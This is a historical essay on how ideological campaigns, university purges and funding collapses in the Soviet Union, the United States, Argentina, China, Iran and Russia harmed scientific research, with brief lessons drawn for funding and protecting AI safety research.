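Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Some of its ideas, such as feedback and the comparison of brains with computers, later influenced AI. Soviet journalists and philosophers began attacking it in 1950, and a philosophical dictionary published in 1954 called it a reactionary pseudoscience.

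The next year the country's main philosophy journal printed a defence of cybernetics by Sobolev, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov and Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist. By the early 1960s official opinion had reversed, and cybernetics was being hailed as "science in the service of communism", according to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*.

Military demand helped cybernetics recover, whereas geneticists had nothing the army wanted as urgently. Soviet engineers were already developing fast digital computers when the attacks started, and military officials were alarmed that the press was mocking the ideas behind the machines, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*. Leading computer scientists responded by denouncing Wiener in print while praising their own work, which used the same principles.

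Hardly anyone in the Soviet Union was a cyberneticist by profession in 1950, so there were also few posts to lose. The people who later took up the subject worked in mathematics, engineering and weapons research, and they kept their jobs, equipment and students throughout the campaign. Geneticists expelled from their departments, by contrast, often had to change fields or go without work. The campaign against cybernetics lasted only about five years, little more than the time needed to train a doctoral student, so most people who had the relevant skills in 1950 still had them in 1955, and no rival school had taken over their laboratories.

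All these differences favoured cybernetics, so comparing the two fields cannot show which mattered most. Gerovitch gives politics a larger role. *The (Soviet) Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how a younger generation after Stalin came to see the computer as an objective source of truth and campaigned in the name of cybernetics for reform in science and society.

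Researchers in other fields, including economics, also used cybernetics as political protection. Soviet economists had suffered badly after 1928, when the government closed the economist Nikolai Kondratiev's institute and persecuted many of its members. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) explains that once mathematical methods were respectable again, universities opened programmes in "economic cybernetics", a label broad enough to include many kinds of quantitative work.

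Rehabilitation brought Soviet cybernetics money and prestige but not full independence. According to Gerovitch, by the end of the 1960s it had become a shallow fashion, and its vocabulary had blended with the official jargon its supporters had once challenged.

Historians disagree about how much lasting damage the attacks did. Medvedev listed cybernetics with biology among the fields where interference had been disastrous. Soviet computing was weak later on. According to the CIA's study, the standard Soviet scientific computer of the mid-1980s was comparable to a common American personal computer. But Soviet engineers kept building computers through the worst of the campaign, and the unreliable machines and shortage of technicians described in the study seem likelier causes of this weakness than a few years of hostile articles three decades earlier.

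### American loyalty investigations

The American government never imposed a scientific doctrine, but from about 1948 to the mid-1950s, committees of Congress and state legislatures questioned professors about their politics and their friends, and legislatures and university boards demanded loyalty oaths. Committees often identified the professors whom universities then fired. In 1948, a committee of the Washington state legislature questioned 11 professors. The University of Washington then held its own hearings and dismissed three who had refused to cooperate, according to Geiger's *Witch Hunting in the Universities*.

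The best-known oath was at the University of California, where in 1949 the governing board, the regents, required staff to swear that they were not Communist Party members. In August 1950 the regents dismissed 31 academics who would not sign, though they did not accuse any of them of being Communists. The state supreme court ordered the university to take them back in 1952, on the narrow ground that only the legislature could set such a test for state employees, but by then the legislature had written its own oath.

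The loyalty oath hit Berkeley's theoretical physicists especially hard. Gian-Carlo Wick refused to sign and moved to Pittsburgh. Geoffrey Chew resigned and went to Illinois, returning to Berkeley in 1957. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had signed, left for Stanford, where he later directed its particle accelerator. These departures weakened Berkeley at the time, but American physics lost much less because all three kept working in the country.

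The number of American academics who lost their jobs is uncertain. The main source is the historian Ellen Schrecker's book *No Ivory Tower* (1986). Schrecker told New Politics in *McCarthyism Then and Now* that the book draws on over 100 interviews and dozens of archives. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books put the total at "a hundred or so". Schrecker objects in *Protecting the Myth of the Ivory Tower* that the dismissals in the book are only a sample, and that professors were also blacklisted.

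The United States had roughly 250,000 college teachers, so a hundred dismissals would be one in 2,500. Even ten times as many would be less than half a percent, compared with the roughly 15 percent of researchers dismissed from German universities in 1933 and 1934. The direct loss of research capacity was therefore small. Any serious national harm must have come from the departure of a few exceptional researchers or from the effect on people who stayed.

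### Qian Xuesen

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen was one of those exceptions. Qian came to the United States from China on a scholarship in 1935, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military during the Second World War and interviewed captured German rocket engineers in 1945.

In June 1950 the army withdrew Qian's security clearance because the FBI suspected that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He decided to return to China, but customs officers seized his papers, and the immigration service detained him for about two weeks. The government began proceedings to deport him as a Communist but refused to let him leave, fearing that he would help China. Unable to work on secret rocket research, Qian turned to control theory and published a textbook, *Engineering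 Cybernetics*, in 1954. The United States let him go in 1955, as China was releasing captured American airmen.

The next year China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy. The country launched its first missile in 1960, tested one with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy who had known Qian, called the episode "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

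How much Qian sped up China's missile programme is a matter of judgement. China's first missile was a copy of a Soviet design, and Soviet engineers helped build the programme before they left in 1960. Without Qian, China would probably still have had missiles, but later, and with fewer people able to continue the work after the Soviet engineers left. The United States, which had gained German chemists through the same kind of exchange in the 1930s, lost little technical capacity when Qian left because it had many other rocket engineers. If a rival has few such people, one departure can help it far more than it weakens the country left behind.

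### The survey of social scientists

Robert Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago, believed that counting dismissals missed most of the damage. "You don't have to fire many teachers to intimidate them all," he wrote in 1954. He was then president of the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties foundation, which paid the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld to study whether teachers were being intimidated.

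In spring 1955, a team of 155 interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges and universities. *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* (Tiede, 2022) describes the survey and the book Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens based on it, *The Academic Mind* (1958). They chose social scientists because they assumed this group had been under the greatest threat.

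Lazarsfeld and Thielens used seven questions to separate worry from caution. Worry included fearing that a student might pass on a distorted version of what the professor had said, and caution included toning down an article to avoid controversy. About half the sample reported neither, a third were worried but not cautious, and a sixth, roughly 400 people, were both. According to an article on the history site Bunk, 9 percent said they had toned down recent writing.

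These figures do not support Hutchins's claim that the whole profession was intimidated, but they also do not show that the investigations did little harm. Nobody could tell how much of the worry was new, because there was no earlier survey for comparison. Two eminent social scientists who reviewed the book disagreed about whether it supported Hutchins. The interviews took place after the Senate censured Joseph McCarthy in December 1954, when some of the fear may have passed, and they could not include professors who had already lost their posts and left the profession. The survey is only indirect evidence about fields like computer science, because no natural scientists took part.

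Differences in apprehension between groups are more informative than its overall level. Professors who were more tolerant of radical views, such as those who would not fire an admitted Communist, were also more apprehensive. Tolerance rose with the quality of the college, as judged by measures such as library size and the share of staff with doctorates. Apprehension also rose with quality, but fell at the very best colleges.

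The sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who had nearly lost a security clearance, suggested that administrators there were better at protecting their staff. Lazarsfeld and Thielens adopted this explanation, but it remained a hypothesis because they had no scale for administrators' conduct. Lazarsfeld later said the study should have concentrated on how much administrations defended their staff.

Later researchers repeated parts of the survey. In 2024 FIRE, an American free speech organisation, asked academics whether they had toned down their writing, and 35 percent said yes, almost four times the share in 1955. The Bunk article argues that the comparison is misleading because professors now write many emails and social media posts, and so have far more to tone down. A survey by the sociologist Neil Gross, reported in History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom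 than in McCarthy era*, found that about a third of social scientists felt their academic freedom had been threatened, compared with a fifth in 1955. Neither comparison separates fear of the government from fear of students, colleagues or the public, so both are weak evidence about political attacks.

### Questions that researchers stop asking

Historians rely on individual cases to learn which research people abandoned, because surveys record only how frightened people say they are. Senator McCarthy accused Owen Lattimore, a scholar of China and Central Asia, of being the top Russian spy in the country. Lattimore gave 11 days of Senate testimony and was indicted for perjury. A court eventually threw the case out, but by then his career was ruined. Other scholars of East Asia "kept their heads down", according to Middle East Forum's *The New McCarthyism in Academe*. Robert McNamara, the defence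 secretary during the early years of the Vietnam War, later wrote that the government had lacked expertise on the region largely because of the purge of East Asia specialists from the State Department.

Such accounts are plausible but hard to test, because no one can count the projects that scholars never start. Even one official can have this effect. According to the CIA's study, V. V. Belousov, the director of a Soviet institute, suppressed work on plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move, because he did not accept the theory.

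Almost none of this is visible in budgets. NSF's budget rose from $3.5 million in 1952 to $134 million in 1959, while American professors were signing loyalty oaths. The Soviet Union kept employing biology professors while geneticists were out of work. A field can keep its funding even when its researchers are no longer allowed to ask certain questions, and anyone who judges its health by spending or by the number of papers may miss the loss for years.

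AI safety research is vulnerable to ideological control because much of it investigates unwelcome questions, such as whether a system that a government wants to use is reliable. A government could increase its spending on AI and still discourage such work, for instance by screening grant proposals for disfavoured topics, as American agencies have done since 2025. Military demand protected the Soviet computing research that the army wanted, and it might protect some safety research too. But an army that wants tests of an enemy's AI may be less keen on public criticism of its own.

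## Universities raided and closed in Argentina and China, 1966 to 1977

Soviet computing survived its critics because the army wanted computers. Argentina's first computing institute collapsed in 1966 under a military government that was attacking the independence of universities, though it had no particular objection to computers. China's universities stopped admitting students the same year. Argentina lost an entire research team, while China kept many of its older scientists but trained almost no new ones for a decade.

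### The raid on the University of Buenos Aires

General Juan Carlos Onganía took power in a coup on 28 June 1966. On 29 July, his government ended the self-government of Argentina's national universities. Their rectors had 48 hours to resign or agree to stay on as delegates of the education ministry. In *29 de julio*, Califa (2026) names six universities whose rectors refused, including Buenos Aires, and three whose rectors accepted.

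Students, professors and graduates occupied five faculties of the University of Buenos Aires in protest. Police cleared the buildings that night with tear gas, rifle butts and batons, and were most violent at the science faculty and the Faculty of Philosophy and Letters. Argentines call the raids the Night of the Long Batons.

The government thought the university's reforms since 1955 had encouraged Marxism. The reformers had also made research central to the university's work, especially in the science faculty. By 1965, 75 percent of that faculty's teachers had full-time posts, compared with 3 percent in engineering or medicine, according to Instituto Ravignani's *Conmemoración 60° de la Noche de los Bastones Largos* (2026), a collection by historians at the university. Full-time posts left teachers time for research. The police were most violent in the science faculty, where the reforms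 had gone furthest.

Those historians also warn against idealizing the years before the raid. Law, economics and medicine had changed little, and the reforms had begun with the removal of academics linked to the overthrown president, Juan Perón. The raid does not account for every departure, because two leading reformers, the sociologist Gino Germani and the historian José Luis Romero, had resigned from their posts before the coup.

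After the raid, the staff argued for weeks about whether to resign. Some believed a mass resignation would shake the government. Others wanted to stay and make the government face the consequences of dismissing them. Philosophy and Letters lost about 60 percent of its teachers to resignations and to dismissals over the following months. The sociology department had 28 professors before the raid and four by March 1967, but the main history courses kept most of theirs.

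Many of those who resigned had contacts who could help them find work abroad. Argentine histories commonly report that 301 academics emigrated: 166 to other Latin American countries, mainly Chile and Venezuela; 94 to the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico; and 41 to Europe. Argentine academics largely decided for themselves whether to leave, whereas in Germany the government had decided who would go. Those in Argentina with the best prospects elsewhere had the least reason to stay.

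### The Instituto de Cálculo

The Instituto de Cálculo, the University of Buenos Aires's institute of applied mathematics, ran Argentina's first scientific computer, a Ferranti Mercury. The institute's founder, the mathematician Manuel Sadosky, was also deputy dean of the science faculty. The university bought the computer from Britain for £152,099 with help from the national research council. The council's president, the Nobel laureate Bernardo Houssay, opposed the purchase because he had won the prize without such expensive tools. Supporters persuaded him to stay away from the meeting that approved the grant.

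The computer, known as Clementina, arrived in 1961. Seven research groups used it, in fields including economics, river engineering and computational linguistics. The institute trained programmers from other Argentine universities and from Uruguay, and used fees from outside customers to support researchers and graduate students. In 1963 the university approved the country's first degree in computer science.

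According to Jacovkis's *The First Decade of Computer Science in Argentina*, all the institute's staff, about 100 people, resigned after the coup, and the institute disappeared for more than twenty years. The police had raided the science faculty's old building, but the institute was in a new one on the university's campus, and it closed because it lost its staff.

Several of the researchers went to Venezuela, including Julián Aráoz, who led the operations research group, and Wilfred Durán, whose team had written a programming language for the computer. The statistician Sigfrido Mazza emigrated to Brazil and helped found its statistical society. Mario Gradowczyk, who modelled rivers, worked in Uruguay and at MIT before becoming a consultant. Others stayed in Argentina but left university research, such as Pedro Zadunaisky, who moved to an observatory and continued to work on the orbits of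 planets and asteroids.

Most of the researchers whose later careers Jacovkis describes did well, so the world lost less than Argentina, which no longer had a place where they worked together and taught students. Before the coup the faculty had been planning a full-length computer science degree, but students had to wait until 1982 for it. Jacovkis thinks the institute's work on Andean rivers could have made Argentina a leader in planning water resources. That is possible, but the project was young and the claim can't be tested. Jacovkis also has reason to think highly of the original institute, since he later worked at the revived one.

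Companies and private centres took over some of the work. Hugo Folguera, a former member of the institute, set up an applied mathematics group at the tyre maker FATE, which Jacovkis calls the first research group in a private Argentine firm. Folguera's death in 1979 and the military government's economic policies brought the group to an end. Private centres for social science also multiplied, but at the end of the 1960s one of them, the Instituto Di Tella, complained in a report that research outside the universities lacked money and a way of recruiting people comparable to the universities' own. These companies and centres employed established researchers but were much worse than universities at producing new ones.

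Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, and the new president, Raúl Alfonsín, made Sadosky secretary for science and technology. The University of Buenos Aires opened a computer science department in 1985. Aráoz came back as a visiting professor, and Zadunaisky rejoined the science faculty. Jacovkis describes the revival as weak at first.

The raid was only one cause of the long gap. Another military government took power in 1976, and many more researchers and recent graduates fled, some of them to Brazil, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Without the second dictatorship, Argentine computing might have recovered in the 1970s. Still, about 100 resignations were enough to close the field's main centre, because the field was new and most of its researchers worked in one place.

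### How China lost a decade of graduates

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 to rid China of supposedly bourgeois influences, and blamed universities for spreading them. The government cancelled the national entrance examination and sent academics to work on farms and in factories. Groups of radical students called Red Guards searched the homes of professionals, beat them and humiliated them in public, and many people died.

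Scholars suffered terribly, but those who survived could return to research afterwards. Most people who turned 18 during these years never had the chance to become researchers.

*Exploring the Impact of Interrupted Education on Earnings* (Meng and Gregory, 2007) gives a more exact timeline than the many accounts that say China's universities closed for ten years. Universities admitted nobody from 1966 until about 1970. Students already enrolled stayed on without formal teaching, then still received their degrees and went to work as teachers, factory workers or soldiers. From 1972 universities admitted small numbers of workers, peasants and soldiers, whom officials chose for their political attitudes or family background. Teaching was poor, partly because many lecturers were still in the countryside, and the authorities now rank these degrees below normal ones. City schools also stopped working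 normally, and senior high schools took no new pupils for up to six years, so many young people would have been unprepared for university even if one had admitted them.

By 1976 the universities had fewer than a tenth as many researchers as at their earlier peak, according to *Education and Innovation* (Huang, Phillips and colleagues, 2020). Tsinghua University in Beijing lost nearly half of its original stock of instruments, by value, and its laboratory staff fell from 1,100 to 500.

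After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping decided to bring back the entrance examination. In December 1977, 5.7 million people sat it for 273,000 places. Everyone who had missed university could apply, but they had to compete with people who had just left school, and many had families to support. In 1981 the government barred applicants over 25. The students who passed the 1977 examination finished their degrees around 1982, so about 16 years separated the last graduates with a normal education from the next.

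### Effects on education, companies and science

Meng and Gregory used household surveys from 1992 to 2002 to measure how much education people lost because of the Cultural Revolution. They compared city dwellers born between 1947 and 1961, whose schooling was interrupted, with those born in the five years before or after. They also used rural people as a comparison group, because most rural schools stayed open.

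The interrupted group had 0.4 to 0.8 fewer years of schooling on average, and the share who earned a four-year degree fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, or about half. Schooling did not fall similarly in the countryside, which is evidence that the closures caused the decline.

The interrupted group earned about as many three-year degrees as older people did, many of them through night schools and correspondence courses. Missing a senior high school certificate did not noticeably reduce people's pay, but missing a four-year degree because of the closures cut it by about half, and the loss was larger for women than for men. Meng and Gregory suggest that training at work can replace senior high school more easily than university. Some of the loss may instead reflect a shortage of graduates, which raises the pay of those who have degrees. *The Long Shadow of the Chinese Cultural Revolution* (Meng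 and Zhao, 2016) found that the children of people with interrupted schooling were less likely to earn a university degree.

Huang and colleagues looked for effects on innovation more than 30 years later. They studied companies on the Chinese stock market from 2008 to 2016 and compared those run by chief executives with and without degrees. When a company changed to a chief executive with a degree, its research spending rose by about 17 percent relative to the average for companies run by non-graduates. Its patent applications rose from about 4.6 to 6.4 a year.

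Companies that plan to do more research might choose graduates to lead them, so the economists used chief executives' birth years to test whether degrees were the cause. Those born between 1948 and 1958 turned 18 during the closures, and were about 10 percentage points less likely to have a degree for reasons unrelated to their ability. With this method, the economists also found that degrees increased research spending and patent applications, though the estimates were larger and less precise. Among chief executives without degrees, those born in these years did no worse than others, so the missing degree seems to matter more than the other hardships of the period. Because the study is about managers, it shows how the closures affected companies' willingness to do research, but not how many capable researchers China had.

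*Production and productivity of Chinese scientists as a function of their age* (Jin, Li and Rousseau, 2003) provides the best evidence on the researchers themselves. It used 131,615 records of authors' ages in Chinese journals from 1995 to 1999. The number of authors peaked among people in their thirties and again, in 1995, at around age 57, with a deep gap in between. In most countries, one would expect many authors in their forties. The older group had trained before 1966, and the missing scientists would have trained between 1966 and 1976.

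Earlier surveys had found the same gap at younger ages. In 1985, the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied the leaders of 1,270 projects and found too few aged 36 to 40. A 1993 survey of 2,426 authors found a gap from 32 to 47. Those people were born between about 1946 and 1961, almost exactly the group that Meng and Gregory identified from school closures. Smaller American doctoral cohorts today would leave a much shallower gap, but it would also move through the profession as those cohorts aged.

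These records mostly cover the first author of each paper, who is often a junior researcher, so they undercount older scientists. They also leave out papers in foreign journals. But the three sources used different methods, and the gap moved into older age groups as that generation aged, which would be hard to explain as an error in the data. Jin and colleagues concluded that a country's scientific workforce takes decades to return to normal after such a shock.

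### China's rise in research

China nevertheless became the world's largest producer of research papers. *Iran's Great Scientific Divergence* (Roohi, 2025) counts 200 to 300 Chinese papers from 1978 in Scopus, an international database of publications. South Korea, with a small fraction of China's population, published 260 that year. By the late 1990s China was publishing more than 20,000 a year, and by 2024 more than a million. Scopus is less complete for older years, so these counts overstate the early growth, but the increase was still very large.

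China's research took longer to catch up in quality than in quantity. Liu (2020) found in *China's SCI-indexed publications* that China had published more papers than any other country in a leading index since 2018, but that other countries' papers still had more influence. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), papers by authors based only in China received 15 percent fewer citations than the world average in 2018 and reached the average around 2024 or 2025. Citation counts may overstate the influence of Chinese research, since researchers tend to cite work from their own country. On these figures, China's purely domestic research took nearly half a century after the universities reopened to reach average influence.

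China could rebuild partly because it still had scientists who had trained before 1966. They were available to teach the students who entered after 1977, and they were still publishing in large numbers in the 1990s. Rebuilding was easier in fields that had kept some of their knowledge and contacts. *A comparative study on communication structures of Chinese journals* (2010) notes that the Cultural Revolution almost destroyed the foundations of the social sciences, while natural scientists kept some links abroad.

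Foreign universities provided much of the advanced training that China lacked. In 1978 Deng decided to send students and scholars abroad in large numbers. At first this made the shortage worse, because many did not come back. Jin and colleagues saw signs of a second gap in 1999, among scientists aged 29 to 33, and attributed it to young researchers going abroad or joining technology companies. The government tried to attract researchers back from abroad. From 1994, for example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences offered returning scientists money to set up laboratories.

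Those who returned could rise quickly because few people were ahead of them. In 2003 Cyranoski reported in Nature that scientists in their thirties were leading research groups in China, while scientists of the same age in the United States and Japan struggled to find such posts. Some Chinese scientists worried that they were taking on too much responsibility too early.

The state also increased its support for decades. China's combined government and company spending on research and development rose from about 0.6 percent of national income in the mid-1990s to more than 2.5 percent in the early 2020s, while the economy grew enormously. None of the studies separates the effect of this money from that of returning scientists, foreign training or China's size. A smaller or poorer country that lost the same share of its graduates might not recover in the same way.

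After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government closed the universities from 1980 to 1983 to remove secular and Western influence. Although the closure was much shorter than China's, the number of university teachers fell from 16,877 to 9,042. Iran published 518 papers in 1978 and 122 in 1984, and did not pass its 1978 total until 1995. Roohi estimates that the country had lost about 551,000 papers by 2024, but assumes that it would otherwise have developed like South Korea, which has one of the fastest-growing research systems in the world. Iran was also at war with Iraq until 1988 and later faced sanctions, so the closure explains only part of the loss.

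China's recovery also depended on other countries having the expertise it had lost. Its students could learn molecular biology or computer science in America because American universities were strong in both. If the United States lost its lead in training AI safety researchers, it could also send students abroad, but only to countries that had built up the field.

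## Sudden loss of research money: Russia in the 1990s and American laboratories since 2000

Argentine and Chinese scholars lost their posts, freedom and funding at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much harm the loss of funding did by itself. Russia after 1991 is a better test, because the state nearly stopped paying for science while scientists became free to travel, work with foreigners and study what they liked. American researchers have had much milder funding losses, ranging from cuts that halved a field's federal budget to grants that arrived a month or two late.

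### The collapse of Russian research budgets

In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had 26.6 percent of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America. The leading basic research took place in the Academy of Sciences, a network of several hundred institutes that depended on block grants from the central government, according to *Science in the New Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers did not compete for individual grants, so they had no other source of funding when the government ran out of money.

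*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) describes laboratories that ran short of supplies and sometimes had no water or telephone service. Many scientists at times went unpaid, and the average Russian wage in 1993 was worth about $26 a month. Between 1991 and 1993, Russian universities lost 35 percent of their researchers, industrial laboratories 31 percent and the Academy 6.5 percent.

Russian universities lost more than twice the share of their staff that German universities lost in 1933 and 1934. Basic science suffered less than that suggests, because the Academy of Sciences did most of it and kept most of its staff. Even so, the number of papers from the former Soviet Union in a leading international index fell noticeably after 1991.

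Many leading scientists took posts in the United States and Europe, and thousands of others left science altogether, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002), who reviewed the decade for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They left because pay was poor, but also because the borders had just opened and private business offered careers that had not existed before.

### Emergency grants from George Soros

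In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years for former Soviet scientists. His International Science Foundation first paid $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 people. Soros wanted to pay quickly, so instead of using peer review, the foundation accepted applicants who had published at least three papers since 1988 in international journals or leading Soviet ones. Applicants also had to declare that they would spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked whether they did.

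The rule created a natural experiment, which Ganguli used to measure the money's effect. A physicist who published two papers in 1992 and one in 1988 qualified, but a physicist whose earlier paper came out in 1987 did not. The two are unlikely to differ much in ability, and neither could have known in 1987 that the date would matter.

Not everyone who qualified applied, and Ganguli could not match every name to the foundation's lists. Scientists whose earlier paper dated from 1988 were only 15 percentage points more likely to appear as recipients than those on the other side of the line. They published about 0.4 more papers each from 1994 to 1997. If the grants caused that whole difference, it came from 15 people in every hundred, so each recipient gained 0.4 divided by 0.15, or roughly 2.6 papers. A fuller statistical model gave a smaller figure for those years, and also covered a longer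 period:

| Outcome | Scientists who just missed the cutoff | Effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994 to 1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers, 1998 to 2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still publishing, 1998 to 2002 | 50% | +40 percentage points |

There was no such gap at a false cutoff where scientists on both sides qualified. The published version of Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) also reports that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the real cutoff.

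Surprisingly, one payment of $500 still made a difference several years later. Ganguli suggests that it supported recipients through the worst of the crisis and kept them in touch with other researchers until conditions improved. The grant may also have given them prestige or confidence, and the data can't separate these effects from that of the money.

The results come from scientists who had published about three papers in six years, not from top scientists. Scientists count as having stayed in science if they published at least one paper in the period, so the measure misses those who kept working but published nothing. Ganguli's rough figure of $100 per extra paper depends on Russian wages in 1993 and can't be used to estimate the cost of research elsewhere.

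Outside Moscow, the grant kept many people in science. In Moscow, where living costs were higher and scientists had more chances of other work or funding, it had no clear effect on whether they stayed in science. But it reduced emigration among Moscow scientists who kept publishing by about 32 percentage points. A further $1,000 for the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists also raised the leaders' output, but seems to have made it easier for them to emigrate later.

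American computer science today resembles Moscow in the 1990s more than it resembles the Russian provinces. A small emergency grant can keep a researcher whose alternative is poverty, but it may do little to keep a machine learning student with a job offer from a technology company. Emergency grants for AI safety research would probably need to be much larger, relative to a student's stipend, to have the effect that Soros's grants had outside Moscow.

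### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematics had been strong in some specialities and weak in others, so the number of new rivals an American mathematician faced depended on their speciality.

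In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' became less productive and were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. Papers by Soviet émigrés made up for the loss, but there is no evidence that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics.

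The German chemists of the 1930s, by contrast, drew more Americans into their fields. This may be because chemists could find work in industry, while mathematicians competed for a limited number of professorships and journal places. If so, a country that gains AI safety researchers from abroad will benefit most by creating posts for them.

### Cuts to a field's federal budget

The United States has never cut science as deeply as Russia did, but its funding for particular fields sometimes falls sharply. In 2004 the government cut spending on university computer science by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from $214 million to $123 million. It justified the cut partly by saying that companies were paying for more university research.

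Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, tested whether company money is a good substitute for federal money. They used payroll and grant records from 22 research universities between 2001 and 2017, and identified 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in a year and later recovered. They then compared about 1,300 researchers who depended on those programmes with 16,700 whose programmes had no such fall.

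Federal agencies do not seem to have chosen already declining fields for cuts. The budgets of the programmes they cut usually recovered in less than three years, and the affected researchers had not been falling behind before the cuts. Interviews with officials suggested that agencies made many of the cuts because they had raised another programme's budget that year. Private companies in the same areas of technology also kept patenting at the usual rate.

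The programmes recovered, but their researchers did not. A typical researcher's federal spending fell by 28 percent and stayed lower for years, probably because people whose grants ran out in the bad year lost staff or changed direction. The effects were weaker among researchers who had won a grant within the previous two years. The table shows what happened to research output each year:

| Output per 1,000 researchers a year | Average | Change after a cut |
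|---|---|---|
| Papers in biomedical journals | 302 | −47 |
| Patents | 2.8 | +3.9 |
| Researchers working at a brand-new high-tech company | 2.3 | −1.8 |

Most of the lost papers were basic research, and many were the kind that scientists cite often. The extra patents were mostly minor ones. Doctoral students and postdocs accounted for much of the fall in start-ups. The cuts also reduced the chance that a researcher worked at a university from about 50 percent to about 35 percent.

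Companies replaced some of the money. Private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that already received it. Federal money made up about 80 percent of the average researcher's funding, so a 28 percent fall would have cut the total by about 22 percent if nothing had replaced the lost money. The total fell by 14 percent, so other sources covered roughly a third of the loss.

Babina and colleagues think the change of funder explains much of the change in output. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, while company contracts often give the sponsor broad rights. More than 40 percent of the company-owned patents belonged to the company that had paid for the research. Private money's share of total funding rose by only about 3 percentage points, but the explanation could still be right, because patents are so rare that a few newly sponsored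 laboratories could double them.

The evidence on publications is the weakest. It covers only biomedical journals, and the overall fall in papers is no longer statistically significant when the economists allow for similar outcomes among researchers in the same department or field. The falls in basic and highly cited papers remain significant after those adjustments. Engineering and biomedical research drove the results, but there is no separate estimate for computer science, so the percentages should not be applied to it directly.

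The finding about ownership is more likely to apply to AI safety research. AI companies have the money and the motive to sponsor university research on their systems, and this research may continue after a federal cut. But a sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publish. That matters more for evaluation, where the sponsor may dislike the results, than for research on how to make training more reliable.

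A longer funding cut gives a better idea of what happens when companies offer scientists plenty of jobs. Until 1970, the US Department of Defense was the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. Under political pressure, it cut that funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and the funding never fully recovered. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found in *Retreating from Science* that universities later employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research.

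Early-career scientists who had depended on this money were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some of them patented more. In the most exposed areas of technology, defence patents that drew on science rose at first, then declined for a long time. Fewer new PhDs also joined defence companies. An industry that hires university researchers after a cut can therefore gain for some years but run short of trained people later. The same could happen to AI companies that hire safety researchers away from weakened departments.

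### What a smaller medical research budget would have cost

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, faced proposals in 2025 to cut its budget by about 40 percent. In response, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat worked out which past research a smaller agency would not have funded. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* explains that they used reviewers' scores to identify the bottom 40 percent of grants from 1980 to 2007. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) describes how they then used patents to link those grants to 557 drugs that the US regulator approved between 2000 and 2023.

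The answer depends heavily on what counts as a link. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* gives the figures:

| Link to research that a smaller NIH would not have funded | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges one of the lost grants | 14 | 3% |
| Strong links to the lost research | 65 | 12% |
| Any citation of the lost research | 286 | 51% |

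MIT's *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* leads with the largest figure. It is a fair measure of how widely the research spread, but it does not mean that half of these drugs would never have existed, because a patent may cite a paper its inventors could have done without, and another funder might have paid for some of the work. The count of 14 drugs is probably too low, since a company can rely on published research without acknowledging the grant behind it.

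The drugs linked to lower-ranked grants were just as valuable as the others, so an agency can't make a large cut harmless by dropping only the projects that reviewers ranked lowest. This probably also applies to AI safety research, because the field is young and reviewers have little experience of which ideas work. The drug figures can't be applied to AI safety, because safety researchers usually publish their methods instead of patenting them, and no public list of approved products shows where those methods end up.

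### Grants that arrive late

A government can harm research by paying late, even if it cuts nothing. The R01, the usual NIH grant for an independent laboratory, runs for four or five years, and the professor can then apply to renew it. About one application in five succeeds. Renewals can be late because Congress has not passed a budget, or because reviewers rejected the first application and the professor had to submit a new version.

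*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) counts a grant as interrupted if at least 30 days passed between the end of one funding period and the start of the next. It covers only grants that NIH renewed, so every laboratory eventually received its money. About a fifth of the grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 were interrupted, and half of the interruptions lasted less than about three months.

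*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) found that laboratories spent half as much as usual from three months before one of these gaps to a year after it, and over 90 percent less in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in pay. Laboratories with other grants cut spending less.

To find out what happened to the people, Tham and colleagues linked university payrolls to tax records, the census and a database of biomedical papers. They followed about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had a single R01, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories that had more than one. The interrupted laboratories did not look weaker than the others beforehand, and those with a single R01 had, if anything, published more. The results changed little when the researchers compared only grants that had needed the same number of applications.

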